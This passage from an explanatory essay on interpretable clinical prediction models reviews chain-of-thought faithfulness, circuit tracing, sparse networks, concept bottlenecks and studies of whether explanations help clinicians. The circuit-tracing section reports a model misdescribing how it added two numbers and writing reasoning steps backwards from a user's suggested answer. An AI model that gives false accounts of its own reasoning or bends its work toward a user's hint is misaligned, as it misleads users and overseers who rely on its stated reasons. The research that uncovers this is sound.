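Jang and colleagues therefore trained a small language model to write a case for survival and a case for death, then answer without stating a verdict. The model's AUC averaged 0.873 across five sets of records, four about deaths in hospital and one about sepsis, compared with 0.870 for the best specialised network, which gave no reasons. The training also rewarded the model for ranking patients correctly, which reduced its average calibration error from 0.180 to 0.038.

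To test the model's reasons, they erased the measurements it had cited in support of the predicted outcome for 1,000 patients. Erasing the same number of measurements at random hardly changed the predictions, but after all the cited ones were erased, the new ranking of patients tended to reverse the old one. When the model rewrote its reasons with half of the evidence erased, it dropped most of the sentences that had depended on the missing measurements.

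This is a better test than deleting one concept at a time, because it can remove several findings that each support the same answer together. It shows that the cited measurements mattered to the prediction, but not that the model used them as the text describes, since a text that only listed the most abnormal results might also pass. The two cases also leave out how the model weighed them against each other, which a doctor would need to know to understand why the risk was 23% and not 60%.

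A language model writes its chain of thought before answering, and the text can affect the answer, so it isn't strictly a post hoc explanation. But nobody can calculate the risk from the text, so a chain of thought doesn't make the model interpretable. Its faithfulness needs testing in the same way as a post hoc explanation's.

Some systems use a language model only to describe another model's predictions. *Standalone LLM and a Pre-specified Agentic Pipeline for Explaining ICU Mortality Predictions* (2026) tries this for intensive care, arguing that a ranked list of features isn't a clinical explanation. The resulting text is a post hoc explanation, and the language model can add its own mistakes to those of the method it describes. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) proposes splitting such text into single claims and checking each one,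 which would at least catch a sentence that contradicted the underlying figures.

### Tracing the computation

Researchers can also look for the causes of an answer inside the network. Its neurons, the small units that each combine many numbers into one, are hard to interpret individually because each usually responds to several unrelated things. This probably happens because the network represents more concepts than it has neurons.

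Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used a method called circuit tracing to get round this problem in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model that Anthropic released in 2024. It works as follows:

1. The researchers train a substitute for the network's neurons. It has 30 million internal features, few of which are active at once, and it learns to reproduce what the neurons do. (These features are patterns inside the network, not inputs such as age.)
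2. They name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it. One might respond to mentions of Texas, for example.
3. For a single question, they calculate how strongly each active feature affects the others and the answer. They drop the weak connections and group features with similar meanings.
4. They go back to the original network, suppress a group of features, and check whether the answer changes as the diagram predicts.

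The last step applies the interventionist idea of a cause inside the network.

In one case, the researchers described a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant and had severe pain in the upper right of her abdomen, a headache, nausea, a blood pressure of 162/98 and slightly abnormal liver tests. They asked the model which one other symptom a doctor should ask about. The model answered visual disturbances, a warning sign of pre-eclampsia, which is a dangerous complication of pregnancy.

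The question never mentioned pre-eclampsia, but features for it were active inside the network. The pregnancy features contributed most to activating them, followed by the blood pressure features. The pre-eclampsia features in turn activated features for its other symptoms, including visual disturbances. Features for gallbladder and bile duct disease were also active. When the researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, the model's most likely answer changed to decreased appetite, a common symptom of gallbladder disease. This is good evidence that the model used the diagnosis to reach its answer.

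Another medical case was less clear. A 45-year-old man had fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles. The model recommended asking about chest pain and gave the risk of a heart attack as one reason. But in the diagram, the features representing that risk got only weak input from the man's symptoms, and Lindsey and colleagues couldn't tell whether the model had really compared the possible diagnoses.

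Tracing can also show that a model's stated reason is false. When the researchers asked the model to add 36 and 59, one group of features estimated that the sum was near 92, while another used the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that it ended in 5. Together they produced 95. Asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. Lindsey and colleagues point out that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training texts, separately from learning to do them.

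They also traced what happens when a user suggests an answer. The model was asked for a multiple of the cosine of 23,423, which it could not calculate, so it worked backwards from the user's suggestion and wrote steps that led to it. When they changed the suggestion, the steps changed to match. When the model was given a problem it could solve, which needed the square root of 0.64, it reached the right answer whatever the user suggested. A hint test can show that the reasoning left out an influence, and here the diagram also showed how the influence worked.

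Lindsey and colleagues say the method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even their published successes cover only a small part of what the network was doing. The substitute doesn't reproduce the network exactly, and the method doesn't explain "attention", the mechanism that determines which earlier words the network uses. In some experiments, they had to push features to several times their normal strength before the answer changed, which suggests that other routes to the answer were missing from the diagram.

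Circuit tracing is a post hoc explanation because people read a substitute model, not the network itself. Its advantage over LIME is that researchers can test the steps it proposes inside the original network.

According to a summary of a July 2026 Anthropic paper, relayed by RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, Claude has a small set of internal representations that it can report on and a much larger amount of automatic processing. If that is right, even a sincere account of its reasons would leave out most of the computation.

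*Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) looks for internal features in ClinicalBERT, a much smaller language model, as it predicts deaths from hospital records. One of the features that pushed its predictions most strongly towards death was for palliative care. Like the do-not-resuscitate order in the Taipei score, this feature mostly reflects what doctors already expected. Suppressing features related to mortality made the predictions worse, while suppressing features that seemed to be artefacts of the records made them better. A hospital could use this method to find and remove a misleading pattern, as Caruana's team could delete a curve, but it would first have to trust the names given to the features.

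### Networks trained to be readable

OpenAI has tried training networks to be easier to read from the start. In an ordinary network, nearly every neuron connects to many others. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, kept only the largest weights after each training step and set the rest to zero. Their sparsest networks kept only about one weight in 1,000.

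Researchers trained these networks on computer code and chose 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether quoted text should end with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, a program searched for the smallest part of the network that could still do the task while everything else was held at its average value. These parts were about 16 times smaller than the corresponding parts of ordinary networks that predicted code equally well.

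The part of the network that closes quotations has 12 components and nine connections. Near the start, one component detects that a quotation has opened, and another detects which kind of mark opened it. A later component finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text. Gao and colleagues show all 12 components in one diagram. Removing parts like this one, while leaving the rest of the network intact, badly damaged its performance on the tasks.

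In a second task, the network had to decide how many square brackets should close a list. It estimated how deeply the list was nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over the whole text. From this account, Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the average and cause the network to close nested lists with too few brackets. The network made this mistake, and so did ordinary networks of similar ability.

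With this method, people directly read the weights that perform the task, so they don't need a substitute model as they do in circuit tracing. For these small tasks, the relevant part of the network is close to being an interpretable model, though the network as a whole isn't. Researchers spent about a day on each of the three parts they interpreted by hand, and the more complicated parts still contained components with several functions.

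Sparse networks also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary networks of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues think building the most capable models this way will be infeasible. They have begun to train sparse networks alongside ordinary ones, with connections that translate between the two. This could help explain an existing network, but the explanation would again be post hoc.

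A 2026 successor, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, finds that many of the remaining weights in such networks can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary networks. The work is still small in scale. It uses the same kind of coding network and another trained on simple stories, and compares them with an ordinary network of about 70 million weights.

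### Networks built from named concepts

Another approach, called a concept bottleneck, makes a network pass its information through concepts that doctors already use. The first part of the network might turn a patient's record into scores for shock, infection and kidney failure, and the second part might add up those scores to estimate the patient's risk. The second part can be as readable as a point score, so a doctor could see that shock contributed most to her patient's risk.

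But a score can carry information beyond what it is named for. Suppose the log odds of death are −9.2 plus 10 times the shock score, which runs from 0 to 1. Two patients are equally deep in shock, but one is 50 and the other is 85. If developers train the whole network to predict deaths, it may learn to give the younger patient a shock score of 0.80 and the older one 0.90, because this improves its predictions. Their risks would then be 23% and 45%. A doctor reading the scores would think the older patient was in worse shock, when his score was higher only because of his age.

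Forcing the score to be either 0 or 1 would remove this hidden information but might make the predictions worse. Gao and colleagues found a similar problem in their sparse networks, where some components, including the signal for nested brackets, carried information in how strongly they were active as well as in whether they were active.

Names can also be too narrow. In Elhadri and colleagues' network for tabular data, the rule for one internal feature in a dataset of adults' incomes describes women aged 18 or under who work at most 24 hours a week. Only 236 of the 978 people who strongly activated that feature fitted the description, so someone who took the rule as the feature's meaning would be wrong about the other three quarters. Inaccurate names like this make the network's final sum harder to interpret.

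Samadi, Nikulina and colleagues (2025), in *GPT-4o and the quest for machine learning interpretability*, used a language model to help organise the inputs of a mortality model for patients on ventilators. GPT-4o wrote a short text about how each feature affects the risk of dying, and a program grouped features whose texts used similar words. A physician named the six groups after causes of death: liver failure, infection, kidney failure, lack of oxygen, heart failure and mechanical ventilation. The researchers then trained a set of boosted trees on each group to predict death, and another set to combine the six predictions.

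On 3,260 later patients at the same hospital in Aachen, the model had an AUC of 0.784, compared with 0.780 for boosted trees that used all the features at once, so grouping the features did not reduce accuracy. For one patient, a SHAP chart showed how much each of the six groups had contributed to the prediction. It was much shorter than a chart with a bar for every feature.

The names of the groups can be misleading, however. The "mechanical ventilation" group includes age, sex and obesity, so a doctor might blame the ventilator for a risk that came mostly from the patient's age. A general marker of organ dysfunction appears in the liver, kidney and heart groups. The "kidney failure" trees learned to use kidney measurements to predict death, not kidney failure.

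All seven sets of boosted trees are black boxes, so the result is still a post hoc explanation, though a better organised one. Samadi and colleagues argue that it would save doctors time and be especially useful to less experienced ones. They haven't yet tested whether doctors understand it better or make different decisions when they see it.

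## Do readable models and explanations improve people's decisions?

An explanation that a doctor can read quickly won't necessarily change or improve her decisions. To find out whether it does, researchers have to watch people make decisions. Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, cite estimates that only about 20% of evaluations of explanation methods involve users, and only about 5% involve real users doing their real work.

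### What to measure

A doctor who understands a model should be able to predict its output for a new patient. She should also follow the model when it is right, override it when it is wrong, and make better final decisions than if she had seen the prediction alone. An explanation can help her do one of these things without helping with the others.

Seeing an algorithm's prediction can also shift a doctor's inclination without changing the final decision. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) describes a study in which British general practitioners saw predictions from a cancer-risk algorithm. Their inclination to refer the patient changed 26% of the time, but their decision changed only 3% of the time.

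Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, distinguish trust from reliance, which is a behaviour. They measure reliance by the "weight of advice", which is how far a person moves towards the model's estimate after seeing it, as a share of the gap between that estimate and the person's first one. If a doctor first puts a patient's risk at 5%, sees the model's 23% and settles on 14%, the doctor has moved 9 of the 18 percentage points, so the weight is 0.5. They call reliance appropriate when people rely on the model where its estimate was better than their own, and don't where it was worse.

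Suppose doctors make a yes-or-no diagnosis for 100 patients, and the model is right about 80 of them.

| | Prediction alone | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors' trust in the model, out of 5 | 3.2 | 4.1 |
| Times they follow it when it is right (of 80) | 68 | 72 |
| Times they override it when it is wrong (of 20) | 12 | 5 |
| Correct diagnoses | 80 | 77 |

The explanation makes the doctors more trusting and less accurate. It persuades them whether the model is right or wrong, so they gain four correct diagnoses and lose seven. But if the model had been right about 95 patients and the doctors had reacted at the same rates, they would have made about 87 correct diagnoses with the explanation and 84 without it. At these rates, the explanation helps only if the model is right more than 87.5% of the time.

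An experiment's result can therefore depend on how many of the model's mistakes the researchers include. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit, but its experiment included only cases in which the advice was correct. In such a test, anything that makes people follow the advice more often will seem to help, even if it would also make them follow wrong advice.

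### The same predictions, with and without the formula

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports the most direct test of a readable model against an equally accurate black box. The researchers asked 1,250 people recruited online to estimate what apartments in New York had sold for. One group had no model. The other four saw the predictions of a model that used either two features or eight, and two of these groups also saw the model's formula, a weighted sum. The researchers chose apartments for which the two-feature and eight-feature models gave the same rounded price, so that these four groups differed only in how the model looked to them.

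People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict, which is close to the functional understanding that Hatherley and colleagues hope explanations will provide. But this didn't improve their own estimates. They followed the model no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box, though they reported being slightly more confident in it. Every group with a model did better on ordinary apartments than the group without one, and would have done better still by copying its predictions.

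The test ended with two unusual apartments, one of them invented by the researchers, with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it predicted a price that was much too high for this apartment. People who could see the formula corrected this error less than people who couldn't.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran three more experiments to find the reason. In the first, with 750 new people and prices closer to the American average, the results were nearly the same. In the second, 1,000 people wrote down their own estimates for all the apartments before they saw any model, and the harm from seeing the formula disappeared. In the third, with 800 people, the harm reappeared, except among those who also saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms. The researchers think the formula had overloaded people with information, so that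 they focused on the weights and paid too little attention to the apartment.

The participants were members of the public using a weighted sum to guess prices, which is very different from a doctor using a three-question tree. The result is still evidence against the assumption that people who can see how a model works will notice its mistakes.

### Clinicians and a biased model

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a 2023 experiment led by computer scientist Sarah Jabbour. The participants were 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients in the United States. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was responsible. They diagnosed two patients without help, then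 six with a model's predictions, three of which came from a deliberately biased version of the model. About half the clinicians also saw image-based explanations of the predictions.

| | Accuracy | Change from unaided |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 73.0% | |
| Standard model | 75.9% | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with explanations | 77.4% | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanations | 63.9% | −9.1 points |

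The explanations restored only about a fifth of the accuracy clinicians lost when they used the biased model, and even that could be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for the explanations' effect ran from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. A moderate benefit is therefore possible, but even a gain of 7.2 points would leave clinicians less accurate than with no model. This matters for regulation because recent guidance had called for explanations to protect against this kind of error.

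### Later evidence from clinicians

In most newer studies, the prediction helps a good deal and the explanation adds little. Nicolson and colleagues asked ten clinicians, nearly all of them sonographers, to estimate the age of a fetus from 65 ultrasound images, first alone, then with a model's estimate, and then with an explanation that compared parts of the image with the model's training images. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes a study with the same three stages, in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with heat maps to help them. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) used a difficult task outside the clinic.

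| Study | Measure | Alone | With prediction | With explanation too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* | Accuracy | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% |
| Nicolson and colleagues | Average error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
| *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* | Accuracy | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |

In each row, the difference between the last two columns could easily be due to chance. In the third study, people became more confident over the three stages, although the explanations had not made them more accurate.

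Explanations also affected people very differently, which the averages don't show. One of Nicolson and colleagues' clinicians agreed with the model 49% of the time before seeing explanations and 98% afterwards, while another's agreement fell from 97% to 69%. Some clinicians made larger errors with explanations than without. Age, experience and opinions about AI didn't predict who would benefit, though the clinicians who later said the explanations had helped them had mostly improved. Self-reports were less informative in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, which tested intensive-care doctors choosing doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. For that study, Nicolson and colleagues report no correlation between how useful the doctors said the explanations were and how much the explanations influenced their prescriptions.

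A few studies found that explanations helped. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), 76 dermatologists were more accurate with predictions and explanations than with predictions alone. Less experienced dermatologists did not benefit more than the others.

Kraft and colleagues worked with eight professionals who score sleep recordings for arousals, which are brief disruptions of sleep. A neural network suggested where the arousals were, with or without an explanation. When the professionals scored a recording first and then checked their work with the network, they were about 30% better at finding individual arousals with the explained version than with the unexplained one. Checking took longer, but seven of the eight were willing to adopt the system with few or no changes. It's hard to tell what made the difference, because the explained version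 also showed the network's confidence and its cut-off. Kraft and colleagues also judged performance partly by the scoring standard they had used to train the network, which favors people who agree with the network.

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a 2026 scoping review, counted 13 studies of how explanations affected clinicians' performance. Explanations improved it in five, made no difference in six and made it worse in two. A count like this gives a small study as much weight as a large one, but it fits the rest of the evidence. Hospitals should test the explanation they plan to use rather than assume it will help.

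### Charts, pictures and sentences

Doctors might gain more from explanations in their own language than from charts. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* compared SHAP charts with written explanations among members of the public and medical students. The format often mattered more than the content, so people may prefer one explanation method to another because it uses sentences, whether or not it describes the model better.

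Doctors like SHAP charts once someone has explained them. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, a set of interviews about heart patients, one clinician admitted not knowing what a SHAP value was, and another was pleased that the most important feature "matches what I would have guessed". A model can rely on the expected feature and still be wrong about the patient, so such a match isn't enough reason to trust it. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, 11 of 12 cardiologists thought reports combining SHAP with text from a language model increased their trust. They were rating the reports, so their answers don't show whether the text would improve a diagnosis.

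In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 623 members of the public to tell harmless moles from melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, in 12 photographs. An AI model classified ten of them correctly. Participants saw its prediction either alone or with a heat map, similar photographs or a paragraph written by a language model.

| Change in the public's accuracy | Prediction alone | With a written explanation |
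|---|---|---|
| When the model was right | +8.6 points | +13.4 points |
| When the model was wrong | −14.6 points | −21.1 points |
| Overall | +4.8 points | +7.7 points |

The invented table shows the same pattern, except that here the model was right often enough that people benefited from following it more. If people had reacted the same way to a model that was right less than about 58% of the time, the written explanations would have left them worse off than the prediction alone.

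Xu and colleagues gave 153 primary care doctors a harder task, naming the skin disease in a photograph. Without help, their first answer was right only 11.5% of the time. With the model's help, accuracy rose by an average of 21.5 percentage points, but by only 17.7 points for doctors who saw written explanations. Predictions without explanations helped the most, but the difference could be due to chance. Zewe therefore overstates the result in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT article about the study, by reporting that clinicians did best with no explanation.

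Wrong predictions hardly reduced the doctors' accuracy, whatever explanation came with them. Xu told Zewe that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the model against their training, while other people use the explanation to form an opinion. This is plausible, and 320 medical students doing the same task relied on the model more than the doctors did. But the doctors were right only 11.5% of the time, so their accuracy also had little room to fall. In Jabbour's experiment, the clinicians started at 73% and their accuracy fell a lot. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, also found that physicians can gain accuracy from a language model and still rely on it when they shouldn't.

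### Why explanations help so little

Information overload explains the apartment results well and suggests some simple remedies. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues propose asking people for their own estimate first, warning them about unusual cases, and hiding the model's details until someone asks for them. Xu and colleagues also recommend that doctors commit to a diagnosis before they see the model's. When doctors saw the model's suggestion and a written explanation first, the share who were never right when the model was wrong rose by 19 percentage points. But the order made no difference to final accuracy, so asking for the doctor's opinion first may help less than its supporters hope.

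Overload can't be the only problem, because even a short explanation may look the same whether the prediction is right or wrong. Suppose two men have the same blood pressure, age and heartbeat, and one dies within 30 days. The San Diego tree rates both as high risk for the same reason. Its explanation is faithful in both cases, but a doctor couldn't use it to work out which man will survive. She can catch a mistake only if she knows something that conflicts with the stated reason, such as that the blood-pressure cuff was broken.

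Post hoc explanations often give her even less to check. *Evaluating Clinical Utility of AI and Explanation to Grade Glioma*, the paper on the neurosurgeon experiment, reports that the heat maps gave doctors no explicit reasons or clinical descriptions to help them spot wrong predictions. A language model can produce reasons, but it can produce them for any prediction, right or wrong. When Xu and colleagues' model misclassified a harmless mole as melanoma, its written explanation cited a standard warning sign, that the mole's two halves didn't match. The mole was slightly irregular, so the explanation was hard to dismiss.

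An explanation can persuade people without helping them judge whether the advice is right. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by about 16%, but the paper warns against taking this as evidence that people became better at telling good advice from bad. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) concludes from earlier research that nearly every kind of explanation changes how much weight clinicians give to advice, without necessarily making them better at recognising wrong advice.

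Researchers can check whether doctors use the information in an explanation by secretly giving them a false one. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a test where doctors choosing insulin doses see a list of features whose contributions the researchers have shuffled. If doctors choose equally good doses with the shuffled list, they can't be learning much from the real one.

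A defender of explanations could answer that in many of these tasks, people had nothing to add to the model's prediction. Nicolson and colleagues' model had an average error of 9.4 days by itself, compared with 14.3 days for clinicians using it, and sonographers don't normally judge a fetus's age by eye. They could have done best by copying the model. The doctors in Xu and colleagues' study saw a photograph but no medical history. A doctor on a ward, by contrast, may know that her patient is frail, or that a high heart rate followed a walk down the corridor, and an explanation could show her that the model didn't account for this.

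This is a fair criticism of the experiments, and hospitals should want tests in which doctors know more than the model. But it doesn't explain the result for the apartment with three bathrooms. Anyone could see that the apartment was odd, yet people who were also shown the formula made less use of that knowledge. The clinicians in Jabbour's study had symptoms, examination results and X-rays, and they still followed the biased model.

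### Who gains from reading a model

Rudin could object that most of the clinical experiments tested explanations of black boxes, which she opposes. None of them compared the decisions of doctors using a point card or a short tree with those of doctors using an equally accurate black box. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran that comparison with members of the public, who made no better decisions with the readable model. This doesn't show how doctors would do with a readable model designed for bedside use.

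A better argument for readable models is that they mainly help the people who build and check them. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues designed the three-bathroom apartment because they could see that the formula overvalued bathrooms, and they say such a weakness would have been harder to find in a black box. Caruana's team found the pneumonia model's asthma term in the same way, and the Münster team found that its model had learned from an outdated blood test.

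Developers also have more time. The clinicians in Nicolson and colleagues' study spent about 20 seconds on each image when they had explanations. The Münster team spent nearly three minutes on each term of its model and could look up how the hospital had recorded its data. A developer who finds a mistake can also fix it for every later patient, while a doctor who notices one may protect only the patient she is treating.

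The evidence for this reply is mostly cases in which someone found a flaw. It doesn't include the flaws that readers missed, and no experiment here randomly assigned developers to readable models or black boxes and counted the mistakes they found. The case is also weaker for post hoc explanations. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice* says that these explanations let heart surgery teams detect implausible behaviour in a model, and LIME exposed the message headers and the snow. But Nicolson and colleagues cite other work in which explanations failed to reveal that a model relied on a misleading pattern. Liu and Yang's simple program found every planted flaw without reading the models.

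If developers and auditors gain the most from readable models, a hospital doesn't have to show doctors the whole model. It could choose a point score so that its staff can check every line before anyone uses it, then show doctors only the predicted risk, a warning if the patient is unusual, and a button that opens the full scorecard.
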